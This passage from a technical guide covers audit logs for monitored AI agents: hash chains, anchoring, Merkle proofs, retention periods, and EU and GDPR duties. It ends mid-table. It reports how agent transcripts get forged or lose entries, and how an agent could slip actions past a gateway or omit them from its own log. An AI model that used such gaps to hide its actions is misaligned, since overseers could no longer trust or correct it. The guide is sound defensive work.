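The standard that many of these tools follow is still changing. OpenTelemetry's short notice *Moved* directs readers to a new repository for the generative-AI conventions. Saving content remains optional under those conventions, and support varies between programming languages, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions*, a guide from the software vendor TrueFoundry.

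Defaults are also a poor guide to what organisations save. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* includes a sample configuration with prompt logging turned on. It argues that ordinary security logs show that a program started or a file changed, but investigators must still work out what the user intended. In *feat(otel): safe tracing*, a proposed change to OpenAI's software, owenlin0 (2026) writes that the company's internal security log deliberately records a lot of content, including tool arguments, outputs and sometimes users' text.

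## Making the log complete and hard to falsify

Encryption and access limits control who can read a log, but they don't make it accurate. An investigator could draw a wrong conclusion from the branch session's log for four reasons. The software could have recorded a permission that the developer never gave. Someone could have edited a correct entry afterwards. The entry for the second delete command could be missing. Or the computer could have lost power after the agent deleted the branches but before the software saved the entry.

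A method that protects against one of these problems may do nothing about the others.

| Property | What goes wrong without it | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| True when written | Faulty or dishonest software records something that did not happen | A separate record from an independent source |
| Unaltered | Someone edits an entry later | A hash chain whose latest value is also stored elsewhere |
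| Complete | Software never writes an entry, or someone removes it | Sequence numbers, outside copies and comparison with an independent record |
| Survives a crash | An entry exists only in the computer's memory when the power fails | Saving the entry to disk before the action |

### Who should write the log

The monitored agent should not write its own audit record, because a fault that affects what it does can also affect what it writes down. In an operating system, a protected core called the kernel writes the audit trail. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that, by contrast, the program under audit writes the agent's transcript and saves it in files that the agent's tools can change. In the paper's tests, all three command-line agents accepted a forged transcript entry.

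Access rules inside the agent may not protect the file either. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four general-purpose agents and found that all of them control file access with the same privileges they use to process input. An attacker who takes over the agent through a hostile message may therefore get past the file controls.

Records can also be wrong without an attack. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied harnesses, the programs that call tools on a model's behalf and usually write the transcript. They ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, as released. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made. When the model sent several calls in one reply, SWE-agent refused the reply and recorded neither the calls nor the refusal, leaving no visible gap in the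 transcript.

Careful reading doesn't reliably identify altered records, so it is a poor substitute for keeping better ones. Dai and colleagues made one change in each of 115 records and asked models and people to pick out the altered ones. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but 42% of the untouched ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the untouched ones.

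A designer can put the code that writes the log in the agent, in a tool gateway (a program that every tool call must pass through), or in the service that receives the action.

| Writer | What it can record about the branch session | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent or its harness | The developer's message, the agent's plan, both delete commands | Anything the harness drops or misreports |
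| Tool gateway | The exact commands, the verdict, the block and the time the second command started | Actions that avoid the gateway |
| Receiving service (the Git server) | Every deletion that took effect, including one from the developer's own terminal | The blocked attempt, the verdict and the developer's reasons |

The gateway is usually the best place for the main log, because it handles both blocked and allowed commands. The command runner in the earlier examples can serve as the gateway if the agent cannot modify it. The Git server's record provides an independent check on what happened.

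The log's writer should also be independent of the people under audit. If the team that maintains the monitor can edit the log, it can remove evidence of the monitor's mistakes. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), a proposed log design, gives the log's operator a signing key that the agent never holds. According to Surapani and colleagues, the cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, has also called for logs that resist tampering by agent systems.

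Dai and colleagues tested an outside record of this kind. They logged all traffic between the harness and the model, along with every process start and file change, and compared this record with the harness's transcript. A message that appeared only in the outside record had been omitted from the transcript, and one that appeared only in the transcript had been fabricated or rewritten. The comparison found 109 of 115 alterations.

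But it also flagged 37 of the 115 untouched transcripts with the exceptions the researchers had named in advance. Most of these alarms had one harmless cause, and only one alarm remained after they extended the exceptions. A later test is more convincing because the researchers set every rule before the runs began. It found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for fabrications flagged none of 84 untouched transcripts.

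Logging only the model's traffic would not be enough. In another experiment, the researchers changed failed software test results to passes before they reached the model or the transcript, so the traffic log also contained the false results. The process log exposed all 11 because it had saved the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded.

None of these tasks lasted more than seven minutes, so the figures may not apply to agents that work for days. This kind of outside record also contains the full conversation, so its text belongs in the restricted content store.

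### Building a hash chain

A hash chain links each entry to the one before it. The software calculates each entry's fingerprint from that entry's content and the previous entry's fingerprint. This example uses short, invented fingerprints because real SHA-256 fingerprints have 64 characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor blocks U-481 | None | 7c1e |
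| 2 | Developer D-12 allows one retry | 7c1e | b05a |
| 3 | U-484 deletes nine branches | b05a | 39d2 |

Suppose someone changes "D-12" to "D-31" in entry 2 to blame a colleague. An auditor who recalculates the fingerprint of entry 2 gets a different value, say e6f4. This doesn't match the b05a still stored in entry 3, so the auditor knows that someone has changed entry 2 or its link to entry 3.

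A more careful forger would put e6f4 into entry 3 and recalculate its fingerprint too. The whole chain would then verify, but it would end in a new value instead of 39d2. The auditor can detect this only with a copy of 39d2 kept where the forger could not reach it.

A hash chain also preserves entries that were false when they were written. Dai and colleagues added a chain to the transcript of aider, another coding harness, and made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after aider wrote them, but the outside record exposed the falsification in every run.

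### Removing the end of the log

Suppose a log has 100 entries and someone removes the last ten. The remaining entries still verify, because each one depends only on the entries before it, and their sequence numbers run from 1 to 90 without a gap. An auditor who had stored the fingerprint of entry 100 elsewhere would see that the log was too short, but one who had stored only the fingerprint of entry 80 would miss the removal, because entry 80 is still in the log.

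Anchoring means storing the latest fingerprint outside the log's own system. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a safety gate for robots, notes that the time between anchors determines how much recent history can vanish without immediate detection. It suggests anchoring after every privileged action where the risk is high, and at the end of each mission in a low-risk simulator. For the branch session, the software could anchor before and after the deletion.

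Sequence numbers help detect gaps in the middle of a log. If the gateway numbers each command on arrival, before trying to save anything, a failed write leaves a missing number. A closing entry with the total number of entries also helps, because a session without one has either crashed or lost its final entries. But a forger who can write valid entries can also write a new closing entry.

Digital signatures make forgery harder because only someone with the private key can produce a signature, while anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the gateway signs every entry, an outsider who edits the file and recalculates the chain cannot produce valid signatures for the changed entries. A forger who takes over the gateway also gets the key and can sign false entries.

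*Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) describes a family of schemes, dating from 1999, that change the key as the log grows. If the gateway erases each old key, someone who takes it over at entry 90 cannot forge valid replacements for entries 1 to 89. They can still write whatever they like from then on.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured what each layer of protection contributes. They tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions, including the last two. A hash chain alone caught nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the final event because no later entry depended on it. Sealing the events in batches of 100 caught those changes too.

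They also tested forks, in which an operator keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people. Each version is consistent by itself, so neither the chain nor the batches caught any of the ten forks. Comparing the versions with outside anchors caught all ten. But an attacker who takes over the machine can still cut off the end of the log unnoticed if there is no copy elsewhere.

The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, compared with 20.3 for plain text logging, and used 512 bytes per event instead of 272. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that, at that size, a run with a thousand recorded events needs about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day need about half a terabyte. Neither total includes the text in the content store.

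Agent Flight Recorder anchors its log on a public blockchain, a shared database that no single party can rewrite. With one event per second and an anchor every 100 events, up to 100 seconds of recent history are exposed to tampering at any time. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events at this interval would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Anchoring every ten events on the cheaper network would cost about $23. These estimates are based on assumed fees, and actual fees change constantly.

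Most organisations probably don't need a blockchain. Even its designers consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Two companies that already trust the same auditor or timestamping service can send it fingerprints of their logs instead. A public chain is most useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust.

### Entries that nobody wrote

Anchors and signatures protect only the entries that reach the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The agent's log is signed and chained, and it passes verification. It lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway shows four from the same account.

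Zhao proves more generally that an auditor who reads only the agent's log can never confirm that the log is complete. For example, an agent might send three approved emails in a month, or it might also send a fourth without approval and leave it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so no check of the log alone can distinguish them, however strong its signatures are. The auditor needs another record that would be different if the fourth email had been sent.

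Showing that a rule was broken takes much less evidence than showing that it was followed. If the rule is "a person approves every email with an attachment", one such email without an approval shows that the agent broke it, even if much of the log is missing. But the auditor has to know that the record of approvals is complete for the relevant period. Otherwise the approval may have existed and disappeared, and Zhao would call the result undecidable.

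In the branch session, the auditor should compare the gateway's log with the Git server's record in both directions. Suppose the server lists ten deletions and the gateway lists nine. The agent may have bypassed the gateway, the gateway may have lost an entry, or the developer may have deleted the tenth branch herself. Similarly, nobody can tell who sent the fourth email in Zhao's example, because the agent shares its account with people. An organisation can avoid much of this uncertainty by giving the agent its own credentials.

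### Proving that one entry is in the log

Priya may want proof that the log records who allowed the deletion, and a Merkle tree lets the organisation give it without showing her everyone else's entries. With eight entries, the software calculates a fingerprint for each, then combines the fingerprints in pairs to make four new ones. It combines those in pairs to make two, then combines the two to make one, called the root, which changes if any entry changes.

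To prove that entry 3 belongs to the tree, the organisation gives Priya the entry and three fingerprints: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8 together. She recalculates the root and compares it with the anchored copy. The proof grows very slowly with the log, so for 100,000 entries she would need only 17 fingerprints, or 544 bytes. To check a hash chain from the beginning, she would need all the earlier entries.

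Someone who can guess entry 4's content could still use its fingerprint to confirm the guess. The organisation can prevent this by adding a long random value to each entry before calculating its fingerprint, as long as it does not disclose the values for other people's entries.

### Deleting content without breaking the chain

If the chain covers the text of the developer's message, deleting the message breaks the chain. The software should instead keep the text in the content store and put a commitment in the routine entry, which is a fingerprint of the text combined with a random value. Anyone who later receives the text and the random value can confirm that they match the entry.

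When the organisation deletes both, the commitment stays in the chain, which still verifies. Nobody can test guesses against the commitment without the random value. *Mandato* (2026) uses commitments this way for sensitive tool arguments. It also claims that an auditor can verify the log's completeness without trusting the operator, but Zhao's argument implies that this is possible only for decisions the software recorded.

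The chain can instead cover the encrypted text. Under the earlier scheme with one key per session, the organisation can then destroy a session's key and leave the encrypted text and its fingerprint in place.

Agent Flight Recorder calculates each event's key from a batch key, and each batch key from one master secret. This lets the operator give an auditor the keys for three events out of a thousand and no others. But erasing a single event's key is not enough to delete it, because anyone with the batch key can calculate it again. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that the operator has to destroy or replace the batch key. Anyone who still has the master secret could recreate the old batch key too, so independent random keys suit deletion better.

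In *Agent Audit Trail*, Sharif (2026) proposes a different method as part of a standard log format. Each fingerprint covers the whole entry, and a "tombstone" replaces any entry that has to be deleted. The tombstone keeps the original fingerprint so that checking software can accept the mismatch between that fingerprint and the new text. However, the original chain does not protect the tombstone's own text, such as the reason for the deletion. A separate entry at the end of the log, recording who deleted what and why, would have the same protection as any other entry.

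The proposal also lets a tombstone keep a plain SHA-256 fingerprint of the deleted content, which leaves short texts open to guessing.

### Saving the record before the action

When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually holds the data in memory for a while before writing it to disk. The program continues as if the data were safe, but a power failure during that time erases it. The program can ask the operating system to finish the write before it continues, which is called synchronising, but it then has to wait for the disk.

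RuntimeGuard-AI V2, Beshane's prototype for recording policy decisions, returns a signed receipt after each decision that shows whether the record has reached the disk. A user who keeps the receipt can later demand the matching log entry, which makes it harder for the operator to remove the entry unnoticed.

| Mode | Median delay | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check only, no record | 0.001 ms | 1.7 million |
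| Signed record, not yet on disk | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Signed record, synchronised to disk | 16.0 ms | About 242 |

Beshane took these measurements on one Apple computer with four requests in progress at a time. The prototype saves records one by one to keep them in order, so extra requests only make the queue longer. The median delay for synchronised records was about 4 milliseconds with one request in progress and 32 with eight.

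The two stages of the check took three seconds in the branch session, so another 16 milliseconds would add about half a percent. The limit of 242 decisions per second is more likely to be a problem. A provider that put all its users' sessions in one such log would soon reach it, but could avoid this by keeping separate logs for groups of sessions, if their disks could keep up.

An agent should not start an irreversible action until the log has safely stored the command, the verdict and any permission. The software adds the outcome after the action. If the computer crashes before then, the investigator finds a command with no outcome and knows to check the Git server. For a read-only lookup, a record in memory is usually enough. If losing a whole disk would matter, the software should wait for a second machine to confirm that it has a copy, because synchronising the log to disk protects only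 the local copy.

The designer also has to decide what happens when the log cannot accept an entry. RuntimeGuard-AI V2 stops completely, because skipping a record would leave a gap. A full disk could then halt every agent in a company, and an attacker could fill it deliberately. A less drastic rule would let lookups continue but hold back deletions, payments and messages to outsiders. Under either rule, the monitor should keep blocking dangerous commands even when it cannot log them.

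After a crash, the prototype removes an incomplete final record, but it will not open a log that has damage anywhere else or a gap in the record numbers. Opening, reading and sorting 100,000 records took just under a second. The prototype seals records by grouping them into signed Merkle trees, which took 97 milliseconds for 100,000 records. An operator with the signing key could still leave out records before sealing, or replace the whole log with an older copy that is valid by itself.

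Ordinary traffic can destroy records too. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a system in which separate components plan, approve, carry out and audit an agent's actions. Its ledger was complete when actions ran one at a time, but it lost 9.66% of the records when two programs wrote at once and 31.32% when eight did. Software that later read the ledger skipped damaged lines without warning.

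Jing fixed the losses by letting only one program write at a time, saving each record in a single operation and synchronising it to disk. Five further runs at each level, with up to eight writers, lost no records, although each write took about 4.5 times as long. A designer who tests a log with only one agent could easily miss the losses.

A large log can also slow down actions. Jing's software looks up each approval in the ledger before it acts. At 50,000 lines, finding a recent approval took 164 milliseconds because the software read the file from the beginning. Reading backwards from the end reduced this to 0.83 milliseconds. Jing estimates that a system making a few hundred decisions a day would reach 50,000 lines within a month or two.

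### Draft standards for agent logs

Sharif's format would standardise several of these practices. It requires software to record a denial before the action could have run, on the grounds that a denial logged afterwards doesn't prove that anything was stopped. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, software must make one record before any action that changes something outside the agent and another after it. The format also includes a hash chain, optional signatures and a final fingerprint for each session, and recommends storing the fingerprint elsewhere. It recommends an independent recorder but doesn't require one, and agents without outside identity checks may write their own logs.

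Each record has a field for whether the software wrote it before or after the action. The field alone is weak evidence, because a dishonest writer can enter a false value. The format also allows, but does not require, a timestamp from an outside service, which shows that the record existed by a certain time.

The proposal is an individual draft, not an adopted standard. It was submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards and lets anyone submit a draft. The IETF's listing for the first version of Sharif's draft, from March 2026, shows no assigned route to publication. The revised version of August 19 is labeled a work in progress and expires in February 2027.

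Its notes on legal compliance also need checking. The August version gives August 2, 2026 as the date the EU's AI Act applies in full, but according to Zhao, a July amendment had already moved the logging duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

Other proposals address some of the same issues. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is another individual draft, and the IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* describes an effort to define common models for audit records. One IETF working group has adopted a draft on agent identity, also unfinished, that requires tamper-evident audit records. Zhao notes that the adopted draft's minimum fields include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient. A log with only those fields could record that the agent deleted branches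 without showing which nine.

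## Setting retention periods and access rules

An organisation has to decide how long to keep each kind of record and who may read it during that time. If it deletes an entry before anyone complains, it can't use that entry to resolve the dispute. But keeping everything adds to the private text in the log every year, and an intruder could steal that text or a court could demand it.

### How late harm appears

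Priya complained a week after the agent deleted her branches. A colleague on three months' leave would have noticed much later, and a client's name leaked in an email might not cause trouble until the next year.

An organisation's past complaints are usually the best guide to these delays. Suppose a company receives ten complaints a year about its monitored agents. Nine arrive within 30 days of the event, and only one in a hundred arrives after 90 days. The monitor checks 300 commands a day. Under the capture rule suggested earlier (every intervention plus 1% of the rest), the software saves the text of about 4.5 cases a day.

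| Text kept for | Cases in the store at any time | Complaints that arrive too late |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 135 | One a year |
| 90 days | 405 | One in ten years |
| 365 days | About 1,640 | At most one in ten years |

A retention period of 90 days looks about right for this company. Extending retention from 30 days to 90 exposes another 270 cases to a possible leak, but makes about nine more complaints answerable per decade. Going on to a year exposes more than 1,200 further cases and makes at most one more complaint answerable.

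Past complaints leave out harm that nobody noticed, so they make the delays look shorter than they are. An estimate based on them also gives a trivial complaint the same weight as one about a disaster. For actions that nobody can undo, such as large payments, the company should plan for the longest plausible delay and could keep the text for a year in those cases only.

### A schedule for the branch session

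The company could use these periods, counted from the day of the session unless the table gives another starting point.

| Material | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary buffer of all recent text | 10 days | Someone may complain about a command that the monitor allowed |
| Saved text, including written reasons and reviewers' notes | 90 days | Covers nearly all complaints |
| Session keys | 90 days | Destroying the key deletes the text, including backup copies |
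| Monthly key for hashing names | 90 days after the month ends | Investigators may need to follow a branch name between sessions |
| List that links codes such as D-12 to people | 6 months | Someone may ask who approved an action |
| Routine record and review labels | 13 months | Evaluators can compare a month with the same month a year earlier |
| Configuration manifests | As long as any record refers to them | Verdicts make no sense without them |
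| Record of who read the text | 15 months | Misuse of the text may surface up to a year after its deletion |

The buffer has the shortest retention period but holds the largest amount of private text. At 300 commands a day, it contains about 3,000 commands, more than seven times as many as the content store. Extending its retention period to 90 days would amount to saving everything.

A review label is a reviewer's judgement of a case, such as "block correct". It reveals little, so it can be kept after the text is deleted on day 90, but reviewers have to finish labelling before then. If they leave the hardest cases until last and run out of time, the software will delete the text of those cases unread, and the labels will describe mostly easy cases. Reviewers' notes often quote the text, so they should be deleted with it.

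The retention periods for different keys can also conflict. If the session took place early in the month, the hashing key would last up to a month longer than the text. During that time, anyone with the key could still confirm a guess at a client's branch name.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of the international AI logging standard ISO/IEC 24970 that national standards bodies voted on, points out that developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running, and that the answer changes over time. This is a reason to revisit any retention schedule. The company could compare its retention periods with the past year's complaints every January.

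### Placing a legal hold

A legal hold is an instruction to keep particular records past their normal deletion date because they may be needed in a dispute. When Priya complains on day 7, the company should place a hold on session 77. The hold would cover the session's text and key, the routine entries, the manifest for configuration C-19 and the line that links D-12 to the developer. The log should record who ordered the hold, why, what it covers and when it will next be reviewed.

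On day 90, the software destroys the keys of other sessions from the same day but keeps the key for session 77, which is possible only because each session has its own key. Keeping the monthly hashing key would leave names from everyone else's sessions open to guessing. The company can instead store the nine branch names with their hashes in the encrypted case file and destroy the hashing key on schedule.

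If the dispute ends on day 140, the software should destroy the session's key immediately, because its normal deletion date was day 90. Starting a new 90-day period would keep the text longer for no reason.

If Priya had complained on day 95, the hold would have come too late to preserve the text. The routine record would still show that the monitor blocked the deletion and that D-12 allowed a retry, and the company could still identify D-12. But nobody could read the developer's original request or decide whether the block was right.

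### Who must keep logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum retention period for logs from systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, track the system's performance after release and monitor its operation. Article 19 requires the provider (roughly, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name) to keep these logs. Article 26(6) places a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

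Both duties apply only to logs under the company's control. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial regulation already requires.

The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed these duties. They apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028.

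Many monitors are not high-risk systems. Annex III doesn't mention software that blocks an agent's shell commands or screens chat messages for abuse, so the six-month minimum probably wouldn't apply to the branch session. But Annex III does list AI that detects cheating in exams and AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour. If the company built a system to rate its developers by how often they overrode the monitor, that system could fall into the second category.

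A monitor may also be part of a larger high-risk system. If a recruitment agent rejects applicants and a monitor can block its decisions, the monitor's verdicts are events in that system's operation and probably belong in its logs.

Article 12 explicitly requires logs to include input data only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the input that led to a match. For other high-risk systems, a company could plausibly delete the full text that the system processed earlier than its routine record, which it would keep for six months or more. It would have to show that the remaining record still served the purposes in Article 12.

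### Minimisation, access and erasure under the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, applies to personal data in a log whether or not the monitor is high-risk. Article 5 limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose and allows an organisation to keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. A record of how late complaints arrive is therefore a good reason for a retention period, unlike the mere possibility that the log might be useful one day.

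Article 15 gives people a right to a copy of their personal data and to information such as why the organisation uses it, who receives it and how long the organisation expects to keep it. Priya could ask for the entries that concern her, even though she took no part in the session. The copy must not adversely affect other people's rights, so the company might have to remove the names of the two clients and of colleagues in the branch list.

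Article 17 lets people demand erasure in several situations, including when the data is no longer necessary. The right does not apply where the organisation needs the data to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims. The developer could not use this right to erase the record of her own approval of the deletion while Priya's claim was open.

Article 18 can instead extend retention. If the company no longer needed the text but Priya needed it for a legal claim, she could ask the company to keep it and restrict its use. She would have to ask before day 90.

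Replacing the developer's name with D-12 is what the GDPR calls pseudonymisation. The GDPR still applies to the log because the company has the list that links the code to her. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered how data protection law applies when an organisation passes coded data to someone else. The case, *EDPS v SRB*, concerned comments that an EU banking authority had collected from shareholders and creditors and sent to the consultancy Deloitte under codes.

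The court held that such data may not be personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people. It remained personal for the authority, which could identify them and had to tell them who would receive it. By the same reasoning, the GDPR might not apply to an outside evaluator's use of the data if the evaluator receives only coded verdicts, but it still applies to the company that sends them.

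Destroying the session key comes closer to erasure. If no copy of the key or the text survives, the encrypted data probably no longer relates to an identifiable person. But the company would have to be able to defend the claim that no copy survives, including in backups and support tickets. The routine record also remains after the key is destroyed and may still be traceable to the developer, so it needs its own deletion date.

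### Two unfinished standards

Neither law specifies in detail what an adequate log contains. Two standards are meant to help, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European draft prEN 18229-1. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one relates it to the AI Act.

The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 covers events, such as a user override, from ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. It requires technical documentation to include retention policies, the reasons for any limits made for privacy, and what happens if the log runs out of memory. It also requires an organisation to protect information according to the different purposes for which people use the logs.

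*EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, reports that under the draft, organisations should keep logs long term only where regulation or other law requires it. They should also have rules on who may read, write or delete the logs. Outside recipients need permission and must guarantee secure storage and later deletion. The summary mentions no fixed number of months.

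The draft *AI trustworthiness framework* from CEN, one of Europe's official standards bodies, is more specific about purpose. It describes traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from automatic logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can use it to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

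A log that meets that test could still be inadequate in Priya's case, because it might show that the approved version of the monitor ran as designed but not what the developer saw before she allowed the deletion.

If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the draft also requires the provider to keep logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it. This follows the same logic as a schedule based on late complaints, but the draft defines harm narrowly, as injury to health or interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of those, so the permanent loss of nine branches would usually fall outside the definition.

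The draft defines an "event" to include an expected change that does not occur, so if a check fails and its verdict never arrives, the missing verdict could count as an event to log.

Neither standard appears to have been published since June 2026. According to Smith, at the start of that month ISO/IEC 24970 was a final draft and prEN 18229-1 was at the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment and vote. StandICT, a European project that tracks computing standards, lists ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* as a final draft and CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* as a draft, but its listings are undated and may not be current.

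A catalogue entry for the European draft gives May 30, 2027 as its expected publication date, about six months before the first high-risk duties apply. The process could be shorter because CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional measure that lets some AI standards skip the final vote after a positive enquiry and defers comments to the next version.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a published standard gives companies legal protection only after the Commission has reviewed it against the Act and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

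### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

A company that sends text to a hosted model also has to account for the provider's copy. The table gives the terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2025 for business customers who call their models through an API.

| Traffic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Deleted within 30 days |
| Flagged as a breach of the rules | No separate fixed period in the API documentation | Text for up to 2 years, classifier scores for up to 7 |
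| Zero retention | Text left out of abuse-monitoring logs, once OpenAI approves the customer | Text not stored after the response, apart from legal and misuse exceptions |

"Zero retention" applies to the text itself and may not cover everything derived from it. Anthropic kept the results of its safety classifiers even for zero-retention customers. OpenAI could keep an image for human review if its scanner identified possible child sexual abuse material. Some features, such as file uploads, also need to store data to work, so a customer has to check each feature as well as the contract.

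Under Anthropic's retention periods, classifier scores can outlast the flagged text they were based on by up to five years. During that time, a customer who disputes a score can learn that the classifier produced it, but nobody can check whether it was right. Keeping the text longer than the scores would be worse for privacy, but once the text is deleted, the score should at least carry a label showing that nobody can review it any more.

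How long a session is kept can depend more on the type of account than on the provider. In August 2025, Anthropic announced a five-year retention period for consumer users who let it train models on their chats and coding sessions. If the developer had used a personal account with training allowed, Anthropic could have kept the branch session for five years, compared with 30 days under ordinary API terms.

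Providers revise these terms, so the company should save a dated copy of the version that applied to each session. The provider deletes ordinary copies of session data long before day 90, so the company can't rely on them as evidence. The provider can keep flagged copies for almost two years after the company deletes its own.

### The New York Times preservation order

A court can suspend a published deletion period. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar claims. They argued that conversations users had deleted might contain evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles.

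On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output data it would otherwise delete. The order applied even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

According to OpenAI, the order affected its Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. Users who had deleted a chat expected it to disappear within 30 days, but OpenAI now had to keep a copy indefinitely. OpenAI said it stored this data separately and let only a small, audited legal and security team open it. The order did not affect zero-retention API traffic, because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve.

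In October 2025, Judge Wang approved an agreement between the parties that ended, as of September 26, OpenAI's general duty to keep new data, except for certain accounts that the publishers had identified. Data that OpenAI had already saved under the order stayed in storage for the case.

In a separate dispute over evidence, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI in November to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

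An organisation should therefore describe a retention period as its normal practice and say that a legal hold can extend it. It should also be able to preserve a narrow set of records, as in the hold on session 77. If it can only switch deletion on or off for everyone, it may have to keep every user's records when a court needs only some of them.

### Deciding who may read what

Short retention periods limit how much a careless or dishonest employee can read, but they don't stop anyone from reading what is still stored. Each group of readers needs a different level of access.

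| Reader | Routine record | Private text |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Versions, delays and errors | None by default |
| Incident investigator | The session under investigation | Relevant items, after a second approval |
| Affected user | Entries about her own actions | Her own messages and commands |
| Evaluator | The cases selected for review | Those cases, with names replaced where possible |
| Regulator | Totals and requested entries | What a formal request covers |

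Article 21 of the AI Act lets an authority obtain a high-risk system's automatic logs through a reasoned request, to the extent that the provider controls them.

When Priya complains, the investigator should submit a request that states its purpose and lists the items needed. The investigator needs the developer's message, the delete command and the list of authors and dates, but not the developer's other activity that week. "Investigating a complaint" is too vague a purpose because it would justify opening almost any session. "Deciding whether D-12 had reason to think the nine branches were unused" is specific enough for the approver to check whether each item is needed.

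The second approver should be someone outside both the investigator's team and the team that maintains the monitor, such as a data-protection officer. If the approver agrees, the software opens those items for 48 hours and then closes them automatically. It should display the text without offering a download, though the investigator could still photograph the screen.

In an emergency, such as when an agent is still deleting branches, there may be no time for a second approval. One engineer should then be able to open the session alone, with an automatic alert to the approver and a review the next working day. The company should count these cases, because a team that declares an emergency every week is effectively working without a second approval.

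The software should record who read each item, when, why and with whose approval. It should record searches too, because a result can disclose something even if the reader opens nothing. An engineer who searches the content store for "Priya" and "resignation" and gets one match has learned a secret. Readers should not be able to edit this record, and someone should regularly compare it with the approvals to catch, for example, an investigator who had permission for one session and opened twelve.

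People whose data appears in the log may have a right to some of this reading record. In *Pankki S*, decided in June 2023, a customer of a Finnish bank, who also worked there, wanted to know which colleagues had looked at his customer data. The EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR entitled him to the date and purpose of each lookup, but to the employees' names only if he needed them to exercise his rights effectively, and even then the employees' own rights had to be considered. Each entry in the reading record should therefore include a purpose written in words an outsider could understand.

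Affected users need a way to object that does not depend on having an account. The developer can object from the notice that appears when the monitor blocks her command, and that notice should include the date the company will delete the text. Priya saw no notice and has left the company, so she needs a published contact address and a way to prove her identity without her old work email.

The company should place the hold as soon as her complaint arrives, before it decides whether she is right. Under the GDPR, it normally has one month to answer a request for her data, and can take up to two more months if the request is complex. The answer should tell her which of her branches the agent deleted and when, that a colleague allowed the command after it was blocked, and how to challenge the company's decision.

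## Measuring the monitor's errors from its log

Priya's complaint concerns a single verdict, but the engineer who maintains the monitor also needs to know how often it is wrong. The estimated error rate depends heavily on which cases reviewers examine.

### Four error measures

Suppose a monitor judges 1,000,000 units in a month and flags 5,000, meaning its verdict calls for an intervention. Reviewers read all 5,000 and find that 1,000 are harmful. They also read 2,000 of the 995,000 unflagged units, chosen at random, and find two harmful ones. That rate of 0.1% implies about 995 misses among all the unflagged units.

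| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | About 995 | About 994,005 | 995,000 |
| Total | About 1,995 | About 998,005 | 1,000,000 |

Evaluators usually calculate four measures from a table like this.

| Measure | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
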